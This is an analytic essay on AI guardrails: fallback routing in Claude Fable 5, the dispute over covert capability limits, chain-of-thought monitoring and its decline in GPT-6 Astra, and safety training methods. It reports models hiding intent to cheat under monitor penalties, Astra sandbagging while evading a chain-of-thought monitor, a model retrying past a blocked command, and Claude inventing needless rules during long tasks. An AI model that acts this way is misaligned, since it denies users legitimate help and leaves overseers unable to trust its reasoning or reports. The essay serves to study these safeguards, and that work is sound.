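Falling back to a weaker model makes sense when the danger lies in what the stronger model adds. If Opus 5 can already answer a toxicology question, sending the question there gives the user nothing new. This logic doesn't apply to distillation, where the user wants to copy a model's reasoning and a fallback would only supply another model's. That is probably why Anthropic blocks those requests. Cyber requests from Opus 5.5 skip Opus 5 and go to Opus 4.8, possibly because Opus 5 has its own cyber classifiers.

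When a fallback occurs, the app reruns the blocked request on the weaker model in the same conversation. It displays a notice and labels the response with the name of the model that wrote it. The weaker model has its own safeguards and may also block the request, in which case the user can edit the message and try again. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

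Text the user didn't write can trigger a flag, because the classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, web search results, saved memories and material from connected services. A student who uploads a term's lecture notes and asks for a revision timetable could trigger the biology classifier because one lecture covers toxins. Checking only the typed message would avoid this mistake but miss a harmful request inside a file. The student may struggle to tell which document caused the switch.

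After a fallback, the app stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If they do, their next question may be flagged even if it is harmless, because the classifiers recheck the original request along with it. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before retrying.

Anthropic also says it is refining these safeguards by considering "account trust signals." In principle, two people could then send the same request and be treated differently because of their accounts.

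### How fallback works for developers

Developers who use Claude through the API, which lets their software send requests to the model, have to set up fallback themselves. By default, when a classifier blocks a request before generation, the API returns an empty response with a stop reason and usually a category. The request still counts as successful, so software that checks only for errors could show the customer a blank space.

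To prevent this, a developer can let the API retry the request on whichever model Anthropic recommends for that category, or name up to three models to try in order. Some categories, such as the extraction of internal reasoning, have no recommended fallback. An ordinary program can trigger that category by accident. If a developer's template includes a field called "reasoning" for the model to fill in, the classifier may flag it as an attempt to copy the chain of thought. Anthropic advises changing the template, since retrying won't help.

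A guardrail can also raise a flag after the model has started writing. If the developer is displaying the answer as it arrives, the weaker model continues from the visible text without access to the first model's chain of thought. If the developer has asked for the answer in one piece, the API discards the partial text and the weaker model starts again.

The API then stores a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the conversation so far, and for about an hour it sends later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. Developers avoid paying for an attempt that would predictably fail again, but harmless follow-up questions also go to the weaker model.

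Blocked requests can still cost money. Anthropic charges for a biology, distillation or frontier-development request even if the classifier blocks it before the model writes anything. It says this makes large-scale attempts to defeat the safeguards more expensive, and that its false positive rates are lowest in these categories. A researcher with a harmless virology question can therefore pay for an empty response. If the classifier blocks a response midway, in any category, the developer pays for the input and the text already written. Anthropic charges separately for a fallback answer, at the weaker model's rate, and gives a credit to offset the cost of processing the conversation a second time.

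How much quality the user loses depends on the task. Anthropic released the model behind Fable 5 in two forms, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, for vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two compares them on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical computing tasks. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and Fable 5, which fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts, scored 84.3%. If the flagged tasks had been typical of the whole set, the expected score would have been

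0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9%

Fable 5 did 2.6 points worse than that. Opus 4.8 may be weaker on the kinds of task that trigger flags, or it may do worse when it takes over a task partway through. With a few hundred attempts per model, chance could also explain the gap.

Fallback also complicates testing, because a score for Fable 5 may partly reflect answers from Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software records which model produced each answer, according to its guide *Fallbacks*.

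Anthropic kept this arrangement when it released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. It also reports about 55% fewer blocks than on Fable 5.1 in early testing. By late November, the smaller models Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also had classifiers that could decline requests.

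### How ChatGPT routes sensitive conversations

To give someone in distress a more careful answer, OpenAI may route their conversation to a slower or more capable model than the one they selected. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations to a reasoning model if it detected signs of acute distress. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

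Later that month, some users of GPT-4o, an older model, objected when ChatGPT began switching models during their conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that this was a test of a system that chose a model for each message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify users of the switch. A person who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore receive an answer from another model and learn of it only by asking.

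By October 2025, OpenAI had begun routing many of these messages to GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster than a reasoning model. The change applied when the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting. A reasoning model may give a more careful answer, but someone in distress has to wait longer for it.

In 2026, OpenAI described updates that help ChatGPT recognise risk that develops over time, instead of relying on a single alarming message. ChatGPT can then calm the conversation, withhold harmful details or suggest a safer alternative. The updates could help when a user mentions losing a job, later mentions a sleepless week, and then asks about the dose of a medicine, because none of these messages would stand out on its own.

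When ChatGPT switches models unnecessarily, the user usually loses less than they would from a refusal, because they still get an answer from a capable model. The main complaint was about consent and disclosure. That complaint became much more serious in June 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would weaken some answers without telling the user.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5's unseen limits

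When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model's classifiers passed flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to Opus 4.8, and users could see when this happened. The system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards, described a different approach to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train a model across many machines. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would limit how useful the answers were without telling the user.

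Anthropic has since rewritten that passage, but Willison (2026) quoted the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. In it, Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and named three methods.

Prompt modification changes the text the model reads. For instance, the system might add an instruction, hidden from the user, to keep the answer general.

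A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to the model's activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + α · v

Here h represents the activations in one layer at a given token, v is the steering vector, and α sets its strength. Researchers often construct v by running the model on two contrasting sets of text and subtracting the average activations for one set from those for the other. If one set contained detailed technical answers and the other vague ones, adding v could make the model's answers more detailed, and subtracting it could make them vaguer. Unlike an activation probe, which only reads the activations, a steering vector changes them, and the changed values feed into every later layer.

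Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of added or adjusted weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A system could use these weights only for flagged requests, which would make the model less capable on one subject.

Some coverage confused these methods with fallback. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the original measure would have switched such users to a less capable model. The original passage explicitly ruled that out, and Fable 5 itself would have written the weakened answer.

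The revised system card confirms that the first version of the safeguards modified Claude's capabilities at runtime. Early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, which led to apparent distress. Anthropic therefore tracked signs of distress during development, and reports that the version it launched did not increase them.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally powerful systems faster, and that those developers might not have comparable safeguards. It acknowledged that it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but they mainly restrain developers who choose to follow them. Technical enforcement would also stop the developers most willing to break the terms.

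After the criticism began, Anthropic also cited national security. A spokesperson told Fortune that the United States and its allies had an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards kept Claude from helping adversaries catch up, for example by optimising their chips. This argument supports restricting the help, but not hiding the restriction.

#### The objections

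The strongest criticism was about trust. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use frustrating but visible filters for cybersecurity and biology. But he argued that a model that becomes less capable without the user being told is misaligned. He could no longer rely on Fable 5 in his own field, because he could not tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. He also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier here, and thought the inconsistency made the measure look like a way to protect its market position.

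Lambert's point about trust applies well beyond the estimated 0.03% of traffic. If an engineer knows that some answers may be deliberately poor but can't tell which, every disappointing answer about training a model becomes suspect. The engineer may spend days looking for a fault in code that the system weakened on purpose. A tester couldn't identify these answers from a record of which model responded, because it would correctly name Fable 5 even when the answer had been weakened.

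Other critics objected to the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected several responses. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while denying that use to others, which would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that scientists working on cancer or Alzheimer's would lose help with the AI part of their research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a pretext for monopoly.

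Making the limits visible answers Lambert's main objection but not Howard's. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a system card review on the forum LessWrong, calls the secrecy a serious mistake but considers it legitimate for Anthropic to want to keep competitors from building frontier models with Fable, even if the motive is partly commercial.

#### The reversal and its cost

On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for the refusal, but it kept the restriction. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Lambert praised the quick response but said it did not fully restore trust.

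Anthropic also explained why it had chosen an invisible safeguard. People can probe a visible one, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can target requests more narrowly, which had let Anthropic release the model quickly and, it said, with very few false positives. It called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible classifiers.

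The reasoning behind this trade-off is sound but incomplete. A visible switch shows the user that a particular wording triggered the guardrail, so someone determined to get help can keep rewording the request until no switch occurs. To counter this, the developer has to block more than the requests it is concerned about, including some legitimate ones. With an invisible limit, each attempt reveals less because a poor answer might have an innocent cause. But Anthropic had announced the limits in a public document, so serious competitors already knew to compare Fable 5's answers with another model's.

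Secrecy also makes it hard to check the claim that there are few false positives. Anthropic relies partly on user reports to find and correct wrongful blocks, and users cannot report a limit they don't notice. Having few complaints about an invisible safeguard would therefore be weak evidence that it was accurate.

The predicted increase in false positives may have been small or short-lived. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, frontier-model development, biology and distillation were among the categories with the lowest false positive rates by September 2026. However, the rate for frontier-model development could still have risen somewhat since June, and it is low only relative to Anthropic's other classifiers.

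In November 2026, after the hidden limits had ended, users again accused Claude of obstructing long machine-learning projects, as Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reported. Edwin Arbus, who handles product and community communication at Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work and attributed some of the complaints to excessive caution. During a long task, Claude may invent extra rules and keep following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, and suggested asking Claude to review its rules and discard those it no longer needed. If that restores normal help, it supports Arbus's explanation for that project. Users who still get poor answers can't tell from the answers alone whether the cause is caution, an ordinary error or a hidden limit.

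## Do guardrails act on the model's reasoning?

The hidden limits on Fable 5 were unusual because they used steering vectors, which change the computation behind an answer, whereas an ordinary classifier only affects whether the user sees the answer. People who claim that guardrails sit around generation rather than within the reasoning path usually have ordinary classifiers in mind. Whether the claim holds for guardrails in general depends on what counts as acting on reasoning, since a guardrail can read the reasoning, stop an answer because of something in it, or shape the reasoning itself.

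### Reading, stopping and shaping

One could run a model twice on the same request with the same random draws, once with a guardrail and once without. If the guardrail only monitors the model, both runs produce identical tokens. If it stops answers, the runs match until it intervenes. If it shapes the reasoning, they can differ from the first token.

In symbols, with x for the context, r for the chain of thought and y for the answer:

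P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

Stopping an answer leaves both factors on the right unchanged. Suppose a model would write answer A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and a guardrail blocks C. Users get A and B as often as before, and a stock reply the other 20% of the time. Shaping changes the factors. It might reduce C to 2% and replace it with a careful answer D, which the model almost never wrote before and which a guardrail that only stops answers cannot produce.

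| Mechanism | What it examines | Relation to reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| String filter, input check, output check, exchange classifier | Request, answer or both | None, unless the operator also gives it the chain of thought |
| Activation probe | Activations | Reads, and the system may stop the answer |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | Chain of thought, usually with the model's actions | Reads, and the system may pause or end the conversation |
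| Fallback | Whatever its classifier examines | Stops one model's answer and has another model reason instead |
| Request for a revision | The finished answer | Shapes the next attempt by adding text to the context |
| Hidden instruction, steering vector, added weights | Whatever its classifier examines | Shapes |
| Safety training | Nothing while the model answers | Shapes, but isn't a guardrail in the narrow sense |

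Revision is a borderline case. When the Polish system Guard has a model rewrite a faulty answer, the first attempt is already complete, but the guardrail's finding becomes input for the second. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a similar check called Auto-review, in which a second model judges certain commands before they run. If the second model blocks a command, it returns a message telling the agent to avoid similar actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around such a block in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The message influences the agent's reasoning as any other text would, and the agent can disregard it.

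Astra is a clearer exception to the claim. OpenAI trained the model with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. With this boundary on, Astra refuses most dual-use cybersecurity requests that it would normally answer. The risk assessment happens outside the model, but the result changes how the model responds. OpenAI does something similar for minors. The system predicts a user's age, and the model then applies limits it learned in training.

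### What a monitor can learn from the chain of thought

In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argued for reading a model's reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They described an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought alongside other information and flags signs of intended misbehaviour. The system could then block the response, replace an action with a safer one, or examine the case more closely.

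A model may write down an intention to misbehave partly because hard tasks leave it little choice but to write out its reasoning. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, which limits how many consecutive steps the model can perform for a single token. To get a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write it down as a token and read it again. A transformer therefore needs its chain of thought for long calculations or plans, just as a person who can multiply 7 by 8 mentally may need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

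The other reason is that models learn from human writing, so they tend to reason in ordinary language even when a task doesn't require it. Models about to exploit a flaw in a task have written "Let's hack". One that had been tricked by instructions planted on a web page wrote that it was transferring money because the website had told it to.

The argument from necessity shows only that a long chain of steps must pass through the written text. The incriminating step may be short enough to stay in the activations while the text contains only harmless work. A model could also come to use words in ways people can't interpret. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and leave open whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. An innocent-looking chain of thought is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than a suspicious one is of a problem.

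OpenAI now uses such a monitor on Astra when the model works with tools. The monitor reads the chain of thought, the conversation and the model's actions, and looks for steps the user didn't ask for, such as deleting files or moving private data. If it detects something serious, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can read an explanation and decide whether to resume. The monitor runs in parallel with the model, so a harmful action may finish before the monitor responds. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* notes that OpenAI also expects its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work.

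For its own training runs and tests, OpenAI adds human review. When the internal system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. This monitoring and review can stop the activity, but they don't change how the model reasons before the pause.

### Why developers avoid rewarding the chain of thought

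Developers have mostly avoided training models against bad intentions detected in the chain of thought, because a model trained this way may stop stating the intention but still have it.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually bases the reward on the final result. The chain of thought affects the reward only by helping the model reach that result, so the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent. Admitting to cheating would lose points in the answer but not in the chain of thought, which is why the chain of thought can contain information that the answer leaves out.

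In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when developers remove this protection. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A weaker language model checked the chain of thought for signs that the reasoning model intended to cheat, and caught more cheating than a monitor that was given only the reasoning model's actions. The team then penalised the reasoning model during training whenever the weaker model found such an intention. The reasoning model learned to stop stating the intention, but much of the cheating continued.

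Suppose a model scores 1 point for cheating successfully and 0 for failing honestly, and loses 1 point for stating an intention to cheat. Open cheating then scores 0, the same as honest failure, while silent cheating scores 1. If the task is too hard to solve honestly, training on this reward favours silent cheating. The penalty would work as intended only if the monitor could also detect unstated cheating, in which case the developer would have less need for the chain of thought.

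OpenAI's current rule is not to show a model's chain of thought to automated graders, the language models that score transcripts during reinforcement learning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought in part of the training for some recent models. OpenAI concluded that this had not damaged its ability to monitor those models, and the reviewer mostly agreed. That conclusion depends on which intentions the tests covered, though, because a model that had learned to conceal one kind of intention could still score well on tests for others.

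Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

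Hiding the chain of thought from graders doesn't remove all the pressure on it. The same weights produce both the chain of thought and the answer, so training the model to write agreeable answers may also make its reasoning more agreeable. The selection of training tasks can also put pressure on the chain of thought. If staff use a monitor to find and repair tasks that allow cheating, they will repair only those where the chain of thought mentions the cheating.

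There is also a serious case for supervising reasoning directly. A developer could reward valid steps, or teach the model to reason more safely on tasks whose results are hard to judge. Korbak and colleagues consider it plausible, though far from clear, that this could substantially improve a model's behaviour. If the improvement were large and monitoring became only slightly less effective, they think a developer might reasonably accept the loss. Baker's experiment shows that penalising stated intentions can backfire when cheating is still rewarded, but not that every attempt to guide reasoning will.

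### The decline in GPT-6 Astra's readability

At first, restraint seemed enough to preserve monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as deception. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. In March 2026, OpenAI still found models' reasoning generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Astra's system card, published six months later, reported a substantial decline in monitorability.

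| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens that obeyed an instruction about their own wording or content | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of the same ability | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon on maths problems without a chain of thought | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate underperformance that a chain-of-thought monitor caught, after an instruction to evade it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

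The top row comes from a set of benchmark questions, each paired with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The older GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7% of cases of that length. Obeying these instructions is harmless, but a model that can control its chain of thought on request might also be able to keep evidence out of it. In one example, Astra had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" and was instructed to think about anything else. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and it then gave the correct answer.

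The maths result concerns whether a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a problem. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for the problems that the model solves half the time. Without written reasoning, Astra's horizon was almost nine times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it can do many more tasks without writing anything a monitor could read. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

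For the last row, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and both did, with accuracy falling from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, Astra's chain of thought rarely revealed that it was underperforming on purpose. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't detect such underperformance by Astra reliably.

Astra sometimes became harder to monitor without being told to hide. In another test, OpenAI told it to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. Astra then wrote much less, and in some successful attacks it wrote no chain of thought. A monitor that could also see its actions caught all of these attacks.

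Even in tests where nobody encouraged evasion, Astra's chain of thought contained less useful evidence, mainly because Astra often wrote very little or nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length, the difference largely disappeared on most tasks but remained on one set of health questions. In those questions, OpenAI added a patient's opinion to the prompt. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of it. Similarly, the chain of thought of the pharmacy's assistant could cite clinical reasons for a dose when the customer's suggestion was actually decisive.

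OpenAI notes that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which staff told the model to evade. Astra also couldn't hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. When it had to solve difficult maths problems secretly while writing software, a monitor with access to everything always detected it. The risk may therefore be largely confined to misbehaviour that needs little written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

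That last reassurance is weakened by its partial dependence on reading the chain of thought. In a simulation of 54,218 programming tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The monitor assigned these flags by judging the model's chain of thought. If Astra's chain of thought reveals less, some of the drop could come from cases the monitor missed. Other tests checked actions directly and also favoured Astra, so its behaviour is probably better, but it is harder to estimate by how much.

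### What caused the decline

Before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that had improved the model's performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking. The 2025 paper had already warned that new designs might let models perform more steps internally without writing them down. After the release, safety researchers criticised Astra for reasoning less in visible text. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the paper that asked developers to report such changes.

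In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes to the model's architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It is also fairly confident that graders did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. This doesn't contradict The Information, because controlling a chain of thought and reasoning without one are different abilities. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, November 2026) reported that better initial training and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase control over the chain of thought.

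All of these are ordinary ways of making models more capable. The same work concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. Hiding the chain of thought from graders avoids one cause of this decline but not the others.

A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fits the pattern: OpenAI found that it evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. The blogger thezvi highlights this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a November 2026 commentary on the model's system card. He expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, although monitors that also check actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI has said that it will not accept further decline in this monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model behaves well in unfamiliar situations. It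 is investigating alternatives, including monitors based on activations.

### Training a model to recall and apply a policy

A developer can teach the model to consult the rules while it reasons, as an alternative to monitoring its reasoning for violations. OpenAI introduced this method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models.

Training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a difficult request and the relevant part of its safety policy, and the model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. Another model, which also has the policy, discards poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules as well as apply them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards answers that comply with the policy,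 and OpenAI gives the grader the answer but not the chain of thought.

OpenAI therefore shapes the chain of thought through examples but avoids rewarding it for looking good. This distinction is reasonable, because training a model to copy a procedure gives it less incentive to disguise its reasoning than scoring that reasoning does. But a model could still learn to recite the policy as a matter of style and reach its answer some other way, so a chain of thought that cites the right rule doesn't prove that the rule determined the answer.

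OpenAI first used deliberative alignment to train o1. In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. But the two models are quite different, so the method may not account for the whole improvement. OpenAI used it again for o3 and o4-mini in 2025.

Deliberative alignment improves the decision about whether to help, but many requests have no good yes-or-no answer. In August 2025, with GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe-completions, which trains the model to limit the content of an answer instead of refusing the request. The reward multiplies two scores:

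reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose someone asks a dual-use chemistry question. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General explanation without the dangerous details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A dangerous answer earns nothing, however helpful it is, and a refusal earns little because it helps so little, so the general explanation earns the most. It corresponds to answer D in the earlier example, which blocking could not have produced. Such an answer might tell the pharmacy's customer not to give a double dose, explain why, and direct her to the clinic that manages her mother's warfarin.

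OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, which it had trained to refuse, and found GPT-5 safer and more helpful on dual-use requests. When GPT-5 made a mistake, its output also tended to be less harmful. The method has since become standard at OpenAI. The main safety measure in Astra's system card is the rate of safe completions, tested without added guardrails so that the score reflects the model alone.

The biology results show that training can help a model handle risky requests safely, but that it can also increase unnecessary refusals, as a lower threshold can. Astra handled 99.8% of severe test requests safely, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 97.0% of dual-use requests, up from 91.1%. It also unnecessarily refused 2.2% of harmless requests, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

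### The case for an outside check

A check outside the model can catch a harmful request that the model fails to refuse. Suppose the model wrongly answers one harmful request in 20, and a classifier misses one in 10. If their errors are independent, one harmful request in 200 gets past both. If the classifier misses every request that the model wrongly answers, the rate stays at one in 20. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less alike.

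People who favour safety training can reply that classifiers are only partly independent of the model. Developers often train classifiers on examples that language models wrote, and a disguised request presents the same misleading text to the classifier and the model. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 succeeded against the model and its guardrails together, though a partly independent check is still better than none.

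An operator can also change an outside check quickly, while a rule that a model has learned to recall stays in its weights until the developer retrains the model. Astra's stricter boundary is a partial exception because OpenAI can switch it on without retraining, but a switch can only select settings that the developer trained in advance.

Classifiers are also easier to audit than trained-in refusals, because auditors can rerun a classifier on stored text, compare its score with the threshold and count its errors. With a trained-in refusal, they have only the model's behaviour and a chain of thought that may not reflect the real cause. This advantage is limited, because a score doesn't explain why the classifier flagged the text. Auditors can measure a probe's error rate, for example, without knowing which concept it detects.

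### The case for working within the reasoning

A guard model is usually smaller than the model it supervises and has to interpret the conversation separately. The supervised model has already done much of that interpretation and can use it to decide which details to leave out. A guardrail can do little more than stop or divert an answer. Even when Guard corrects an answer, a language model writes the correction.

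Outside checks such as probes and chain-of-thought monitors recover some of the information that a string filter misses, but they still can't turn a dangerous answer into a useful one. This limit has an advantage, as the Fable 5 dispute showed, because users can usually tell when a guardrail has stopped an answer but not when a system has weakened one.

A more basic weakness of safety training is that the model applies the policy to its own understanding of the situation. If a user convinces it that a criminal request comes from a hospital, more careful reasoning about the policy may not help, because the model has the facts wrong. Safety training also includes no independent way to discover its own failures. Chain-of-thought monitoring has been one such way, so Astra's decline is a problem for safety training as well as for guardrails.

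OpenAI treats the model's own alignment as its main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. That order makes sense for quality, because a guardrail doesn't need to intervene when the model writes a safe and useful answer. But better training doesn't necessarily reduce the need for outside checks, because as a model gets better at controlling what it writes, its writing alone becomes weaker evidence that the training worked.

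### Does the claim hold?

Most guardrails don't change the model's reasoning, but some do. Filters and text classifiers usually have no access to it. Activation probes and chain-of-thought monitors read it, and the system may stop an answer because of what they find, but they don't change how the model reached that answer. Anthropic's withdrawn limits on Fable 5 did change the reasoning, and OpenAI's switchable boundary on Astra changes how the model responds, so guardrails can't be defined as controls that leave the reasoning unchanged. Training has the strongest influence on how a model handles a dangerous request, so the model's reasoning is already constrained before any guardrail intervenes.

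## How often do guardrails stop legitimate use?

Harmful requests are so rare in ordinary traffic that most of a guardrail's flags fall on harmless ones, even when the guardrail is accurate. Suppose a system handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. Its check catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.05% of the other 999,990, or about 500. The share of flags that are correct is then

9 / (9 + 500) ≈ 1.8%

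The example is invented, though 0.05% is also the share of live traffic that Anthropic's probe and classifier flagged in their trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In general, if π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, s the share of those that the check catches, and f the false positive rate, then

share of correct flags = π·s / (π·s + (1 − π)·f)

When harm is much rarer than false positives, the share of flags that are correct is close to π·s / f. Catching the tenth harmful exchange would raise that share only to 2.0%. For half of the flags to be correct, the developer would have to cut wrongful flags from 500 to 9 while still catching as much harm.

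A developer may reasonably run such a check even though it diverts about 56 harmless exchanges for every harmful one it stops. The check is worth having if missing one harmful exchange would do more than 56 times the damage of wrongly flagging a harmless one. Help with a biological weapon easily meets that condition, particularly if wrongly flagged users still get an answer from a slightly weaker model. Stopping one insult probably doesn't justify refusing to answer 56 patients.

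That ratio is an average, and a developer who looks only at the average will set the threshold too low, because the flags added by lowering it are wrong more often than average. In the self-harm example from the first section, a threshold of 0.6 produced 1,000 wrongful flags and 36 correct ones, or about 28 wrongful flags for each correct one. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 added 900 of those wrongful flags but only 8 of the correct ones, or about 112 for each.

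### The safety margin

Some wrongful flags are deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to flag a band of requests it knows are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A request therefore has to look clearly safe to get through.

Suppose a classifier gives a request for a working exploit a score of 0.9 and a question about a crash in some login code a score of 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 blocks the exploit request and allows the question, but it also allows the exploit request if someone disguises it well enough to bring its score down to 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 adds a margin that stops the disguised request but blocks the login question too. The margin also limits the damage from small evasions of the classifier, which usually reach only material that Anthropic considers unlikely to be harmful.

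A classifier can follow its policy perfectly and still stop a good deal of legitimate work. Under the four cybersecurity categories that Anthropic published in July 2026, blocking an administrator who is analysing logs is a classifier error. Blocking someone who is scanning publicly accessible systems for an honest reason may be intentional, as part of the safety margin, and the policy is to block penetration testers even when they have been hired to do the work.

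### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a larger safety margin than at any earlier launch. It said at the time that the safeguards were stricter than ideal, and that it had accepted this to release the model quickly. It then publicly moved the boundaries of these safeguards several times.

In biology and chemistry, the margin was so wide that Fable 5 passed most requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons, but the company was no longer confident that this was enough. It worried about well-resourced attackers, and its models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Researchers use this type of virus to deliver gene therapies,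 but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. If the pharmacy had built its assistant on Fable 5 that month, the question about a missed warfarin tablet might well have gone to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. It is tempting to read this as a false positive rate of up to 5%, but a fallback rate counts correct flags as well as wrongful ones. It also counts sessions, which can contain many exchanges. If a classifier flags 0.05% of exchanges and its flags are independent, the chance of at least one in a session of 100 exchanges is

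1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

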